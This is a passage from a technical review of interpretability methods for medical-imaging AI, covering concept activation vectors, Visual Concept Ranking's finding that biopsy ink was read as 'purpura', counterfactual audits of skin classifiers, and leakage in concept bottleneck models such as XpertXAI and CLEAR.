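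The TCAV paper's medical example was a model that grades diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina from diabetes, from 0 to 4. At grade 4, the TCAV scores were high for signs that doctors use and low for an irrelevant one. At grade 1, the score was also high for a type of aneurysm typical of grade 2, and the model often mistook grade 1 for grade 2. A doctor said she would like to tell the model to give those aneurysms less weight at grade 1. The explanation fits the errors, but it would be stronger if removing the aneurysms from the images also lowered the model's grade.

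### Vectors that stand for more than their label

Nicolson and colleagues examined how a CAV can mislead even when it passes the usual tests. They built Elements, a set of artificial images of coloured and textured shapes, to control which features determine the class.

In one version, triangles could have any colour but only triangles could be red. The TCAV scores for the class "striped triangles" were high for stripes and triangles, as they should be, but also for red. The network had classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles correctly, so Nicolson and colleagues think it probably didn't use colour and that the "red" vector partly represented "triangle", which they call entanglement. But a network could give red a little weight and still make no mistakes. Recolouring the triangles would have been a better test. The same ambiguity would arise in a hospital whenever drains and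 pneumothorax occur together in the films used to fit the vector.

The TCAV score can also depend on the layer. For one shape in Elements, it indicated a positive influence at one layer and a negative influence at the next, although probes at every layer detected shapes with over 93% accuracy. Layers rarely disagreed completely, but for 23% of the concept and class pairs in Elements, and 14% in a network trained on ordinary photographs, at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that each layer represents a different part of the concept, in which case the scores measure slightly different things.

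A vector can also encode position. When all the striped objects used to fit one vector were on the left, it represented "stripes on the left". Similarly, a pneumothorax vector fitted mostly to right-sided cases might be of little use for the left lung.

Their medical test shows how hard these problems are to notice. They trained a melanoma classifier to an AUC of 0.91 and fitted CAVs for 12 features that dermatologists use, such as irregular streaks or irregular blood vessels. With random images as negatives, the CAVs distinguished images with the feature from other images with only 50–65% accuracy, when guessing would give 50%. Using images without the feature as negatives raised this to 60–75%.

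The TCAV scores looked good in both cases. They were consistent across layers for many of the concepts, and irregular features raised the melanoma score, as a dermatologist would expect. Someone who looked only at the scores would have concluded that the classifier reasons like a dermatologist. But with the second set of negatives, the vector for regular blood vessels was more similar to the one for irregular blood vessels than to any other, probably because both had the same negative images. A vector that doesn't distinguish regular from irregular vessels represents neither, so Nicolson and colleagues decided that none of the scores for medical concepts could be interpreted.

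The vectors did better with features that should be irrelevant, such as a ruler in the photograph, detecting them with 80–90% accuracy. Even so, the scores from two layers conflicted on whether a ruler makes a melanoma prediction more or less likely. The two vectors differed by less than one percentage point in accuracy, so there was no good reason to prefer either.

### Text in place of labelled images

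Labelled examples of each concept are expensive in medicine. Nicolson, Gal and Noble (2024), in *TextCAVs*, avoid them with an image-text matching model, which already places words and images in one space of numbers. They train a linear map, h, to convert that model's lists of numbers into the hidden states of the classifier they want to explain. A second map converts in the other direction, and training also penalises any text or image that comes back changed after a round trip. If T(c) is the matching model's list of numbers for a phrase c, the concept vector is

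v = h(T(c))

After that, testing a new concept takes only a new phrase. At the last hidden layer it doesn't even take an image, because the classifier's score is a weighted sum of that layer's numbers and the gradient is therefore the same for every film. (A TCAV score at that layer could only be 0 or 1, so TextCAVs ranks phrases by the sensitivity itself.)

To test the method, the team deliberately biased a training set by removing every MIMIC-CXR patient who had atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung) but no tube, pacemaker or other support device. They trained a classifier on the remaining patients and ranked 5,000 sentences from radiology reports by their effect on its atelectasis score. Support devices appeared in 44 of the top 50 sentences, compared with 13 for a classifier trained on the unaltered data.

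The method detected a shortcut that the researchers knew was there. The shortcut was also extreme, since every atelectasis case in training had a device. The 13 sentences from the normal classifier are harder to explain. That classifier may have learned a milder version of the same shortcut. The map h may be inaccurate, or the gradients may be noisy, and the team says it can't tell which. The matching model may also have learned from reports that tubes and atelectasis tend to occur together. A hospital auditing a classifier it bought would face the same uncertainty, without a clean version of the classifier for comparison.

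### Testing 20,000 words at once

Researchers first applied these methods to classifiers with a fixed list of outputs. Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, extend them to VLMs that generate text. Their method, Visual Concept Ranking (VCR), tests a whole dictionary of concepts, so a researcher needn't guess in advance which shortcut to look for. They applied it to OpenFlamingo, an openly available VLM from 2023 that is much weaker than current models. VCR works as follows on skin photographs.

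1. OpenCLIP, a general image-text matching model, computes how similar each photograph is to each entry on a list of 20,000 common English words and some dermatological terms. These similarities replace hand-made labels.
2. The researchers run each photograph through OpenFlamingo with a prompt that ends "The lesion is" and save the hidden state at the last position. For each word they find the weights w that minimise ‖Aw − y‖² + λ‖w‖², where A holds the hidden states, y holds the photographs' similarities to that word, and λ sets the penalty on large weights. Scaled to length one, w is the concept vector.
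3. They take the log-probability of "malignant" as the output, compute its sensitivity along the vector for each photograph, and average the results. Sizes count here as well as signs, so the five films in the earlier example would score 0.
4. They repeat the procedure on resampled sets of photographs and use a t-test to find words whose average score differs from zero. The threshold is 0.05 divided by the number of words, or 0.0000025 for 20,000.

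The calculation takes 60 to 90 seconds on one graphics card for 328 photographs, and going from 500 words to 20,000 adds only 8 seconds. The significance test is less strict than its threshold suggests, because running more resamples of the same photographs makes the p-value smaller without adding any new data.

### A benchmark with known effects

Janizek and colleagues first tried VCR on simple drawings. They used eight pairs of features, such as red or green, square or circle, and left or right. For each pair, they fine-tuned OpenFlamingo to label drawings "positive" or "negative", and varied how strongly the features correlated with the label. They then used a balanced set of new drawings to measure each feature's true effect, calculated as the model's average probability of "positive" for drawings with the feature minus its average for drawings without it.

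Across 800 combinations of feature and training run, VCR's score correlated with the true effect at r = 0.53, so the scores account for about 28% of the variation in the effects. For six pairs, r was above 0.6. VCR failed on both pairs that concerned position (left or right, and top or bottom). This is a serious gap for radiology, where the side of a finding matters and a hospital's text marker sits in the corner of the film.

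The benchmark also makes VCR look slightly better than it is. For two pairs, the researchers' planned words were not significant, so they chose others from the top of the ranking. They replaced "empty" and "filled" with "loops" and "spots", and "striped" and "solid" with "bars" and "cube". The new words are reasonable descriptions of the drawings, but someone auditing a real model wouldn't know which features to match them with.

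A simpler method did slightly better in this benchmark. It correlates each photograph's similarity to a word with the model's output, without using the model's hidden states. Janizek and colleagues used it as a stand-in for an audit based on MONET, an image-text matching model that Chanwoo Kim and colleagues trained for dermatology in 2024. Such an audit can also be used on commercial models whose hidden states are private.

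Correlation can mislead auditors when the audit images differ from those the model was trained on. Suppose a model detects pneumonia from cloudy areas in the lungs and ignores the text marker on the film. If most pneumonia films at the auditing hospital have the same marker, the marker will correlate with the model's output, and the auditors will wrongly conclude that the model uses it as a shortcut.

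The second benchmark recreates this situation. In training, one feature always went with "positive", while a second appeared in 10% of positive drawings and 90% of negative ones. In the audit images, the second feature appeared in 80% of positives and 20% of negatives. Across 60 training runs, VCR gave the second feature a negative score, the direction the model should have learned, in 92% of runs, compared with 18% for the correlational method. Both methods were right about the first feature in at least 98% of runs.

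The researchers designed this test so that relying on correlation would fail, so the 18% was expected. The 92% is more informative, although they counted a negative score as correct because of how they had set up the training. The first feature was enough to label every drawing, so a model could have ignored the second, in which case neither direction would be right.

VCR's advantage must come from the regression in step 2. The benchmark used the last layer, where a word's score is close to a weighted sum of the hidden state, as in the "Yes" and "No" equation for pneumothorax. If λ is very large, w becomes proportional to Aᵀy (with the columns of A centred), and VCR's score becomes, up to scale, the covariance between the word's similarities and the model's output, which is almost exactly what the correlational method measures. With a smaller λ, the regression can separate two features that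 tend to occur together, provided enough images show one without the other. In this benchmark one image in five did. In a hospital where nearly every pneumothorax film shows a drain, VCR would have far fewer such images for separating the two.

### Surgical ink under the name of purpura

Janizek and colleagues then examined a strange result from a 2025 dermatology study by some of the same researchers. ChatGPT-4o had classified skin lesions about equally well on light and dark skin, but adding solved examples to the prompt improved its accuracy on dark skin and reduced it on light skin. OpenFlamingo showed a similar pattern, and its hidden states can be inspected.

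They ran VCR separately for light and dark skin, with and without examples in the prompt. In three of the four settings, "tattoo", "purpura/petechiae" or both significantly raised the probability of "malignant". Purpura and petechiae are purple or red spots caused by bleeding under the skin. The photographs that scored highest on these vectors mostly showed blue or purple ink, which dermatologists often use to mark a lesion before a biopsy, rather than tattoos or bleeding. Ink is a shortcut because doctors tend to biopsy lesions that already look suspicious.

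The exception was light skin with examples in the prompt, so VCR predicted that ink would raise the probability of "malignant" only in the other three settings (dark skin with or without examples, and light skin without them). To test this, the researchers generated close-ups of skin with Google's Gemini 3 and drew four purple dots on each. All four results matched the prediction, including the lack of an effect on light skin with examples. A prediction this specific is harder to get right by luck than a general claim that ink matters.

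Earlier work had shown that skin classifiers rely on ink. The new finding is that this reliance can change with the prompt, and differently for different patients, while the model's weights stay the same. Janizek and colleagues suggest that the example photographs may have contained different amounts of ink on light and dark skin. Someone could check this by counting. If a clinic changed its examples, an earlier audit might no longer apply.

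The concept names can mislead anyone who sees only the ranking. A dermatologist who reads "purpura" next to a prediction of malignancy would assume the model had detected bleeding under the skin. She might disagree with its reasoning or check the patient again for purpura, but she would have no reason to suspect that the model had responded to a colleague's pen marks. The medical term makes this wrong but plausible explanation more convincing than "purple marks" would.

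"Purpura" is at least nearly right, since ink and purpura are both purple marks on skin. In a test on ordinary photographs, the 25 words most associated with fish included "aquaculture", "carp" and "freshwater", but also "Suriname", "syndicate" and "Syrian". Among thousands of words, some will be associated with the right photographs for no useful reason. Janizek and colleagues deal with this by looking at the highest- and lowest-scoring photographs for each word. A clinical display would need to show those photographs too, and someone would have to interpret them.

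They also ran VCR on 400 CheXpert films, asking OpenFlamingo whether each was normal. "Wiring" was one of the top words for "abnormal", and the films that scored highest for it showed pacemaker wires, heart-monitor leads and other devices. The researchers call this an obvious shortcut. It probably is, though a radiologist might also hesitate to call a film normal if it showed a heart pump. The researchers didn't test the shortcut by adding or removing wires.

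### What an experiment on generated skin can show

Drawing dots on an image leaves the rest of it unchanged, so any change in the model's output comes from the dots. It is harder to draw conclusions about patients from these images.

The generated skin had no lesions, so OpenFlamingo may have treated the four dark purple dots as the lesion mentioned in the prompt. That would raise the probability of "malignant" even if the model had learned nothing about biopsy markings. Adding ink next to real lesions would distinguish between the two explanations, as would comparing purple dots with brown or green ones. Removing ink from real photographs would be an even better test.

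The outcome measure adds another uncertainty, because the researchers recorded the log-probability of "malignant" without comparing it with that of "benign". If the dots made both words more likely, the log-probability of "malignant" would rise even though the diagnosis hadn't changed. The researchers also made ten rotated, shifted or cropped copies of each image to increase statistical power, but ten copies of one image provide less evidence than ten different images.

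The same problem is worse in two other experiments. VCR had linked "neck", "teeth" and "hair" to lower probabilities of "malignant", and the highest-scoring photographs showed faces, necks and scalps. The team confirmed that the probability was lower for generated images of faces and scalps than for plain close-ups of skin. None of these images contained lesions, according to the paper's appendix, although its discussion describes the test as a comparison of identical lesions on different parts of the body and warns of missed diagnoses. The result shows that OpenFlamingo gives "malignant" a lower probability for a healthy face than for a healthy patch of skin, which may be sensible. Testing whether it would miss a melanoma on the scalp would require photographs of melanomas.

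The realism of the altered images also matters, and it varies by type of image. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals* reports that experts couldn't tell generated colour photographs of the retina from real ones, but did better than chance on cross-sectional scans. Even an image that experts mistake for real may contain traces of the generator that affect the model being tested.

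### Letting dermatologists name the differences

VCR starts with words and then looks for images. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues did the reverse in an audit of skin-cancer classifiers. They released it as a preprint in 2023, titled *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, and *Nature Biomedical Engineering* published it in 2025 as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI*. Janizek and his senior colleague Roxana Daneshjou worked on both projects, so the two methods don't come from independent groups.

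The audit covered five classifiers, including two publicly available smartphone apps. For each classifier, the team trained generative networks to turn a real photograph into two altered versions, one that the classifier scores as benign and one that it scores as malignant. These are called counterfactual images because they show changes to the photograph that could change the classifier's answer. Training discouraged changes that didn't affect the classifier's output. The team compared the two altered versions with each other because any blur or tint that the generator adds to every image would appear in both.

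Two dermatologists independently examined the pairs, in random order and without knowing which image the classifier labeled malignant. They first said which image looked more like a melanoma and then listed the differences. Over thousands of images, their answers gave a profile of each classifier in dermatologists' terms.

Darker pigmentation of the lesion was the most common difference for all five classifiers and appeared in most pairs. It nearly always pushed the prediction towards melanoma, as it would for a dermatologist. The exception was the classifier ModelDerm on close-ups taken through a skin microscope, a type of image it had never been trained on. Three classifiers also used irregular pigment patterns, as dermatologists do.

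Other differences, such as the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph, had no obvious medical meaning. *More than skin deep* (2024), an article from the University of Washington's Allen School, reports that the pinkness of the skin around the lesion and the presence of hair also influenced at least one classifier. Pinkness can depend on the lighting, so the same mole might get a different score in different light.

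This approach largely avoids the problem with "purpura", because a dermatologist who sees purple ink in one image and none in the other can call it ink. The team also checked each pair on the classifier itself and discarded pairs that did not get opposite predictions. But the approach takes much more work, because the team had to train ten generative networks, one for each classifier on each of two image collections, and the dermatologists had to examine the results by hand.

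With this method, a pair of images often differs in several ways, so the team can't say how much each difference contributed to the classifier's output. DeGrave and colleagues warn that how often a difference appears doesn't measure its importance, because frequency also depends on how many photographs the feature is relevant to, what the generator can easily change, and what dermatologists can notice. Dermatologists could miss a subtle change that has a large effect on the classifier. Janizek and colleagues add that generators struggle with changes that cover most of an image, such as moving a lesion from the arm to the face, and VCR did detect body parts.

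### Generating hypotheses or certifying a model

Janizek and colleagues describe VCR as a tool for generating hypotheses that people must then interpret and test. Their results support that description. The concept was labeled purpura in the ranking, but when they looked at the images they saw that it was ink, and they tested this idea by drawing dots on images. If they had stopped at the ranking, they would have reported that OpenFlamingo uses purpura to diagnose skin cancer.

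The benchmarks are a reason not to treat a clean ranking, one with only sensible medical words at the top, as evidence that a model is safe. VCR missed both position features, so a model that relied on a marker in the corner of a film might still get a clean ranking. The method also can't name anything that OpenCLIP fails to recognise, which could easily include the thin line of a small pneumothorax. In the melanoma test by Nicolson and colleagues, the TCAV scores agreed with dermatologists even though the vectors behind them were close to useless.

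The method's 92% success rate comes from drawings with two features, one of which was always reliable. No comparable figure exists for real photographs, where nobody knows every feature a model uses. Even if the method shouldn't have to be perfect, since every test of a medical device has gaps, the 92% doesn't show how often it would succeed on real photographs. How well a concept vector works on images from another hospital is a separate question.

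Finding faults is a more realistic use. An article by Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, describes the counterfactual audit mainly as a way for developers to find and correct problems. A false alarm leads to some extra testing, whereas false reassurance could let a fault reach patients.

Results from altered images are stronger evidence than the concept vectors that suggested the alterations, and they hold even if those vectors are wrong or mislabeled. Suppose a clinic digitally adds ink to 500 of its own photographs of lesions with a known diagnosis, and the model changes its answer for 60 of them. The clinic would know that ink can change 12% of the model's answers for its patients with that prompt. If no answers changed, the clinic could stop worrying about ink, but it would have learned nothing about the effects of rulers, hair or lighting.

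## Models that answer through named concepts

Janizek and colleagues had to inspect photographs and run an experiment to find out that OpenFlamingo was responding to ink. A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is designed to make this detective work unnecessary. It scores a list of named findings and then computes the diagnosis from those scores alone:

c = g(x)

y = f(c)

Here x is the image, and g is a network that turns it into a list of concept scores c, usually between 0 and 1. The diagnosis layer f computes the diagnosis y from those scores alone.

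A VLM that lists findings before it names a disease is not a CBM, because it still has access to the image when it generates the diagnosis. Developers can still build a CBM from a VLM. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) treats any system as a CBM if a language model answers fixed questions and a rule maps the answers to a decision. For example, a hospital could ask MedGemma ten yes-or-no questions about a film and apply a fixed rule to the answers.

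### Correcting a concept

Suppose a diagnosis layer for heart failure adds up three concept scores like this:

log-odds = −4.5 + 2·effusion + 3·enlarged heart + 2·edema

A film scores 0.9 for effusion, 0.9 for enlarged heart and 0.1 for edema. The log-odds of heart failure are 0.2, a probability of 55%. The radiologist notices that this is a front-to-back film, which makes the heart look bigger than it is. She sets the "enlarged heart" score to 0, and the probability of heart failure falls to 8%.

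The main attraction of a concept bottleneck model (CBM) for clinicians is that they can edit the concepts it predicts and get a new diagnosis. A radiologist can disagree with a heatmap or a TCAV score, but she can't change the diagnosis by editing it. Whether editing a concept has the effect she intends depends on how engineers trained the part of the CBM that predicts concepts and the part that uses them to predict the diagnosis.

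Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, set out the options. In independent training, engineers fit g to labelled concepts and fit f to the true concept labels, so f never encounters g's scores until the model is in use. In sequential training, they fit g first and then fit f to g's scores. In joint training, they fit both at once by minimising

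λ·(concept error) + (diagnosis error)

where λ sets how much the concepts matter. With λ at zero the result is an ordinary classifier whose "concepts" are just intermediate numbers.

### Bottlenecks fitted to an existing model

Training a concept bottleneck model (CBM) from scratch requires images labeled for every concept, which are rare in medicine. Engineers can instead add a post-hoc bottleneck to an existing model without labeling every training image by hand. They freeze the model, fit a projection from its hidden states to concept scores, and train a new diagnosis layer on those scores. They take the concept labels from a separate dataset or use another model to label the images.

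A CBM trained from scratch is a new model, so its scores are not evidence of what MedGemma or any other model encodes. A post-hoc bottleneck can provide some evidence about an existing model, because its projection usually amounts to a set of linear probes or concept activation vectors. If its effusion score matches radiologists' labels on new patients, the frozen model encodes effusion in a form that is easy to extract. But the bottleneck can't explain the original model's output, because a new diagnosis layer replaces it. For example, a post-hoc bottleneck on MedGemma's image encoder could not explain why MedGemma answers "No" to a question about pneumothorax, because the bottleneck doesn't include the language model that produces the answer.

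### The second decimal place

Suppose a CBM has to detect lung cancer and "effusion" is the only concept on its list. Two patients both have an effusion. One of them also has a mass, which isn't on the list. The concept network gives the patient without the mass an effusion score of 0.71 and the patient with the mass 0.79. The diagnosis layer is

P(cancer) = sigmoid(50·(score − 0.75))

which comes to 12% for 0.71 and 88% for 0.79. A screen that shows "effusion present" for every score above 0.5 would be right about both patients, and would show the same explanation next to opposite diagnoses. The network has stored the mass in the second decimal place of the effusion score.

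This is called leakage. A concept score contains information beyond the named concept, and the diagnosis uses it. Leakage also breaks concept correction. If a radiologist confirms that the patient without the mass has an effusion, the software replaces the score of 0.71 with 1, and the probability of cancer rises from 12% to over 99.99%, even though the model had also scored an effusion as likely.

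Joint training encourages leakage, because moving a score from 0.71 to 0.79 hardly changes the concept error but can greatly reduce the diagnosis error. Sequential training also allows leakage, since f can learn to use any patterns in g's scores.

Parisini and colleagues distinguish two forms of leakage. In concepts-task leakage (task leakage for short), a score contains more information about the diagnosis than the true concept does, as in the example. In interconcept leakage, a score contains more information about another concept than the two concepts share in real patients. For instance, the effusion score might be slightly higher whenever the heart is enlarged. If a radiologist then sets "enlarged heart" to 0, the effusion score still contains information about the old value, and the diagnosis layer may continue to use it.

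They measure task leakage for concept i as

CTL_i = max(0, [I(ĉ_i, y) − I(c_i, y)] / H(y))

Here c_i is the true concept, ĉ_i is the model's score for it and y is the diagnosis. H(y) is the entropy of the diagnosis, its uncertainty before anyone looks at the image. I(a, y) is the mutual information, or how much knowing the value of a reduces that uncertainty. The result ranges from 0 (no extra information) to 1.

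Take 200 hypothetical patients. Half have an effusion, and half of those have cancer. Nobody without an effusion has cancer.

- A quarter of the patients have cancer, so H(y) = −0.25·log₂(0.25) − 0.75·log₂(0.75) = 0.81 bits.
- Knowing whether there is an effusion settles the diagnosis for 100 patients and leaves a coin toss, or 1 bit, for the other 100. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.5 bits, so I(c, y) = 0.81 − 0.5 = 0.31.
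- If the model scores every harmless effusion 0.71, every malignant one 0.79 and everyone else 0.10, the score settles the diagnosis for all of them, so I(ĉ, y) = 0.81.

The leakage score is (0.81 − 0.31) / 0.81, or about 0.62. The measure for interconcept leakage has the same form, with a second concept in place of the diagnosis:

ICL_ij = max(0, I(ĉ_i, ĉ_j)/√(H(ĉ_i)·H(ĉ_j)) − I(c_i, c_j)/√(H(c_i)·H(c_j)))

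In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) train one classifier to predict the diagnosis from the true concepts and another to predict it from the true concepts plus the model's scores. They measure leakage as how much less uncertain the second classifier is. In the example, that difference is 0.5 bits. They tested the method only on artificial data, and with small samples it sometimes produced negative values, even though true leakage can't be negative.

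Both measures count as leakage any information that a yes-or-no label can't express. If 0.79 meant a larger effusion than 0.71, and larger effusions were more often malignant, the leakage score would be above zero, even though a radiologist might be happy for the model to use effusion size. A high score is therefore a reason to find out what the extra information is.

### Why accuracy doesn't reveal leakage

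Parisini and colleagues trained two CBMs on artificial pictures of coloured 3D shapes. Both reached 100% accuracy on the concepts and the final task. When the researchers replaced every concept score with its true value, one CBM's task accuracy stayed the same and the other's fell by 67 percentage points, even though this change should not harm a model that already gets every concept right. The only difference in training was that the CBM that lost accuracy had a smaller λ.

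Incomplete concept lists also cause leakage. When Parisini and colleagues removed a large share of the concepts, leakage rose in 14 of 15 comparisons. Their medical dataset contained skin-lesion photographs, each labeled benign or malignant and annotated with 18 concepts describing the lesion's appearance. A classifier given the concepts' true values was 99.9% accurate with all 18 and 84.0% accurate with the reduced list. Joint training encourages a CBM to make up that difference by leaking. Few lists of radiological findings determine a diagnosis as completely as those 18 concepts did, so this problem is probably the norm in radiology.

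The evidence for the leakage measure is weaker on the medical data. Across models, task leakage correlated with the accuracy lost after correction at r = 0.49 on skin lesions, compared with 0.72 on bird photographs and 0.54 to 0.84 on artificial data. A hospital could use the measure to compare two versions of a model, but it would poorly predict the effect of a particular correction.

Raising λ reduces leakage but doesn't eliminate it, and above a λ of about 10 the models either got worse at the task or leaked more again. Training f and g independently and rounding the scores to 0 or 1 is more reliable. Parisini and colleagues measured almost no leakage in such models, since 0.71 and 0.79 both become 1 and f never sees g's scores during training. Makonnen and colleagues cite earlier work in which rounded scores still leaked, though less, so rounding without independent training may not be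 enough. Independent training with rounding also reduces accuracy whenever the concept list is incomplete.

Concept embedding models instead replace each score with a vector of numbers, which makes them more accurate but lets them leak much more information. Parisini and colleagues cite an experiment on bird photographs in which researchers removed up to 90% of the concepts. The accuracy hardly changed, so it can't have depended much on the concepts they removed.

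### Corrections that make the answer worse

Most tests of CBMs have little to do with medicine. Skirzyński and colleagues reviewed 123 papers published since 2020 and found that 72 used the bird dataset and 7 used CheXpert. Real datasets also have unknown errors in their concept labels, so the group made a benchmark of cartoon robots. A known rule assigns each robot to one of two fictional types based on features such as the shape of its feet. A standard network with no bottleneck was 88% accurate on this benchmark.

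| Source of the concepts | CBM accuracy, no corrections | After perfect corrections | After corrections by a simulated expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| The concepts in the true rule | 84.5% | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Concepts people would list from a sample of robots | 77.6% | 85.7% | 80.5% |
| The same list, labelled by CLIP | 71.9% | 53.6% | 52.3% |
| Chosen by a language model | 72.7% | 64.1% | 55.4% |

When CLIP, a general image-text matching model, labelled the concepts, replacing the concept-based model's scores with the true values lowered accuracy by 18 points. To find out why, Skirzyński and colleagues replaced each model's scores with the same scores rounded to 0 or 1. Accuracy fell by a similar amount, even though rounding changes no concept from present to absent or the reverse. The models had therefore depended on the exact decimal values of the scores. The team reports the same drop on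 two real datasets.

The second row shows a different problem, an incomplete concept list. The list covered only six of ten foot shapes, and 40% of the test robots had one of the missing four. Even with every listed concept corrected, the CBM classified 77% of those robots correctly, compared with 92% of the rest. A radiologist would face the same problem if the list omitted the finding that decides a patient's diagnosis.

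The simulated expert was right about each concept 80% of the time. With the true concepts, the CBM did better when this expert corrected at most one concept per robot (88.6%) than when it corrected all the uncertain ones (86.0%), because more corrections also meant more mistakes. In another test, a language model made the corrections. It was also about 80% accurate, but it recovered only 11% of the possible gain, compared with 42% for the expert. Its errors were concentrated on the concept that needed correcting most often. No people took part, so these figures don't show how well radiologists would do, but they suggest that a trial should record which concepts clinicians get wrong as well as how many.

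### Random concepts that work as well as real ones

*On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, June 2026) tested bottlenecks whose "concepts" were random directions in the hidden state. On a standard set of everyday photographs, accuracy rose with the number of random directions, and bottlenecks with real concepts were only marginally more accurate than random ones of the same size.

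Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, a₁ and a₂, and an engineer labels a₁ + a₂ "effusion" and a₁ − a₂ "enlarged heart". Half the sum of these two "concepts" is a₁ and half their difference is a₂, so the diagnosis layer can recover the original hidden state and diagnose as well as before, even though the labels are meaningless. Real hidden states are much longer, but Schmalwasser and colleagues argue that they vary in far fewer ways than their length allows, so a modest number of random directions can be enough to recover them.

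High accuracy is therefore no evidence that a post-hoc bottleneck's concepts mean anything. To test the concepts more directly, the team used Elements, the artificial shapes that Nicolson and colleagues built, to compare the trained final layer with the correct rule for combining the concepts. If the "red", "striped" and "square" scores are right, the correct rule should work on them.

| Source of the concept labels | Concept accuracy on the task images | Final accuracy, trained layer | Final accuracy, correct rule |
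|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, same kind of image | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels with 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| True labels, very different images | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Grounding DINO, an object detector | 85% | 100% | 4% |

With Grounding DINO, final accuracy was 4%, close to the 3% expected from guessing among the 36 classes, although concept accuracy was 85%. Any given concept is absent from most images, so a detector that rarely reports it can still be right most of the time. Medical findings are often rare too, so sensitivity is a better measure of a concept detector than accuracy.

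The random errors did little harm because they averaged out during training, but the detector's errors were systematic, and the projection learned them. Errors in radiology reports are also often systematic, such as when intensive-care reports leave out an enlarged heart.

None of these data were medical. Grounding DINO learned from natural photographs, so plain shapes on a white background may have been unusually hard for it. But one of the team's checks would be easy to use in a hospital, and it needs no concept labels. They trained a simple classifier to distinguish the images used to fit the concepts from the images in the task. The more easily it could do so, the less accurate the concept scores were on the task images, with a correlation above 0.9. If a classifier can easily separate a hospital's films from the ones the vendor used, the vendor's concept scores may be less accurate on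 the hospital's films.

### XpertXAI and the judgement of one radiologist

In *Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection*, Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2025) built a chest X-ray CBM called XpertXAI. A radiologist spent about 20 minutes listing key phrases for six labels, which became 17 concepts such as "mass", "nodule" and "irregular hilum" (the hilum is where the airways and vessels enter the lung). Software then searched MIMIC-CXR reports for the phrases and skipped negated mentions, so the team got concept labels without anyone looking at the X-rays.

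The team trained the two parts independently and used a decision tree as the diagnosis layer, which is a good choice for avoiding leakage. The tree learned from concepts that were either present or absent in a report, so its cut-offs should lie between 0 and 1, usually at 0.5, and it would treat scores of 0.71 and 0.79 alike. The team didn't report a leakage test or try correcting concepts, so this argument rests only on the design.

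XpertXAI's F1 score for the six labels was 0.866, compared with 0.740 for an ordinary classifier of the same type. An F1 score combines precision (the share of positive answers that are right) and sensitivity, and it can't exceed both. Yet the ordinary classifier's F1 score is higher than both its precision (0.555) and its sensitivity (0.731), so the team must have averaged the figures over the labels in different ways. They also describe splitting image-report pairs into training and test sets, but don't mention whether they kept each patient's films together. The gain in accuracy needs confirming before anyone takes it as evidence that a bottleneck doesn't make a model less accurate.

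A radiologist with more than ten years' experience rated the explanations for 60 films, 40 with cancer and 20 healthy, from 0 (clinically irrelevant) to 3 (fully relevant). XpertXAI explained each film by naming the two highest-scoring concepts, and these explanations got a 3 on all the healthy films and most of the cancer films. Heatmaps from three common methods mostly got 0, and often highlighted clear lung or areas outside the lungs. The radiologist's only complaint about XpertXAI was that it sometimes confused masses with nodules.

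This comparison relies on one person's judgement of what looks relevant, so it measures plausibility. It also favours XpertXAI, because the relevant concept for a healthy film is "unremarkable". That restates the diagnosis in a radiologist's words, and any model that correctly calls the film healthy could add it. The "cancer" films are those that MIMIC-CXR's software labelled "lung lesion", a category that also includes harmless nodules.

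The tree takes all 17 scores as input, but the screen shows only the two highest, whether or not the tree relied on them. A diagnosis could therefore depend on a low score for "consolidation" that the radiologist never sees. Showing the branches that the tree followed would fix this, and the design makes that easy.

### CLEAR and its reviewers

Han, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained the encoders of CLEAR, the most ambitious radiology system of this kind, on 873,342 pairs of chest X-rays and reports. They released a preprint in January 2026 and later published the article in *Nature Biomedical Engineering*. In its title, they call CLEAR "an auditable foundation model for radiology grounded in clinical concepts" (*CLEAR*, 2026).

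A language model split the training reports into 368,294 short observations, such as "mild cardiomegaly". CLEAR computes how well a new X-ray matches each observation, combines the matches into a shorter list of numbers, and derives the diagnosis from that list. Because every observation has a weight, a user can list the ones that contributed most. Nature Biomedical Engineering also published the reviews and replies in a *Peer Review File*.

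One reviewer called the interpretability "conceptual rather than actionable". The reviewer wrote that radiologists would still have to judge whether the concepts the model listed came from valid findings or from artefacts of the dataset, such as position markers and devices.

Han and colleagues replied with an experiment and a survey. The experiment used a classifier for "enlarged cardiomediastinum", a widening of the heart and the central chest, which they had fitted to CLEAR's concepts with MIMIC-CXR labels. Its AUC was only 0.727, and its top observations were mostly about atelectasis (partly collapsed lung), which often has the same label in MIMIC-CXR. When they kept only the 49,167 observations about the central chest and refitted the classifier, the AUC rose to 0.784. They argue that a model without concepts cannot be repaired this way.

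Listing atelectasis was useful and led to a real improvement, but it is less clear that the repair removed the atelectasis shortcut. Han and colleagues point out that the refitted classifier's top observations are all about the central chest. Nothing else could appear, because they had removed all the other observations. The 49,167 observations also hardly form a bottleneck. Image-text matching models usually summarise an image in several hundred to a thousand or so numbers, and Schmalwasser and colleagues showed with random directions that far fewer "concepts" can be enough to recover the whole summary, including its information about atelectasis. A better test would have been to check whether films with atelectasis and a normal central chest still got high scores.

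CheXzero, the older matching model without a concept layer, did better on this finding without the MIMIC-CXR labels than the concept model did after the team repaired the labels' effects. CheXzero had an AUC of 0.896 when the team compared each film with the finding's name, and 0.728 after they fitted a classifier with the labels.

For the survey, three radiologists who did not know CLEAR's ranking rated the ten most important observations for each of 13 labels (130 pairs). On average, they judged 89.8% diagnostically relevant, 10.2% valid but not specific to the diagnosis, and none to be artefacts. For enlarged cardiomediastinum, they judged only 20% relevant, which fits the atelectasis problem.

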